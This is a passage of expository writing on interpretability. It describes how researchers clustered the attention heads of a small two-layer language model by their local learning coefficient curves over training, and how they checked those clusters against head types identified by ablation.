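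If a cluster has no known mechanism, researchers would first have to find a candidate. They could remove each attention head in turn and look for one whose removal raises loss more on the cluster than on its matched tokens. They should then test that head on new tokens, because the largest effect among several hundred heads will look large partly by luck. Removing one head at a time can also miss a mechanism that either of two heads can carry out alone.

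### Clustering attention heads

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by clustering parts of the network directly. They used the same two-layer model, with eight attention heads per layer, whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into five stages. They estimated the local learning coefficient, the complexity measure used to identify those stages, for each head's weights while holding the rest of the network fixed. Repeating the estimate throughout training gave one curve per head.

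They determined what each head does without using these curves. They identified previous-token, current-token and induction heads mainly by where the heads attend. For each head, they also replaced its output with its average and collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. For many heads, these tokens mostly completed common phrases, including phrases with gaps. The researchers called such heads multigram heads, and some of them specialize in closing brackets and quotation marks.

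The clusters matched the types well. With three clusters, k-means divided the first layer into the current-token head, the two previous-token heads and the five multigram heads. There are 168 ways to divide eight heads into groups of these sizes, so a perfect match by luck is unlikely. With two clusters in the second layer, three of four clustering algorithms separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. K-means with time warping grouped the induction heads with two bracket-matching heads, but stopped doing so when the number of clusters was raised to three.

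The researchers also trained the model three more times and applied the clusters from the first run. In the second layer, two clusters separated the induction heads from all the others in every new run. Given the sizes of the clusters, this would happen by chance about once in 1,800 attempts. Results in the first layer were less consistent, and in one run the current-token head never stood out. Standardizing the curves before clustering had little effect.

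Wang, Hoogland and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye, and with only eight curves per layer, the usual measures of cluster quality were not much help. They can't verify that their complexity estimates are accurate, although they have some confidence in how the heads rank. Still, their study follows the procedure above more closely than any of the token studies, because it uses independent labels, several algorithms, repeated runs and ablations.

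Attention heads are easier to test than tokens because each head's curve belongs to a part of the model that researchers can remove, while a cluster of tokens doesn't identify any such part. Heads also have no frequency, so researchers don't need to match them for it.

The ablations do reveal a complication for token clusters. At step 8,500, one first-layer head mainly helped predict a particular set of phrases. By the end of training, removing it mostly harmed predictions of closing brackets and similar tokens. The head seems to have started passing information to a bracket-matching head in the second layer. That second-layer head came to depend on the first layer's multigram heads for nested brackets, but hardly at all for simple ones.

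Two closing brackets can therefore depend on different parts of the network, and the part that matters can change during training. An ablation at the final checkpoint might show that a cluster's tokens share a mechanism that did not contribute to the original drop in their loss. To explain the drop, researchers would need to repeat the ablation at checkpoints shortly before and after it.
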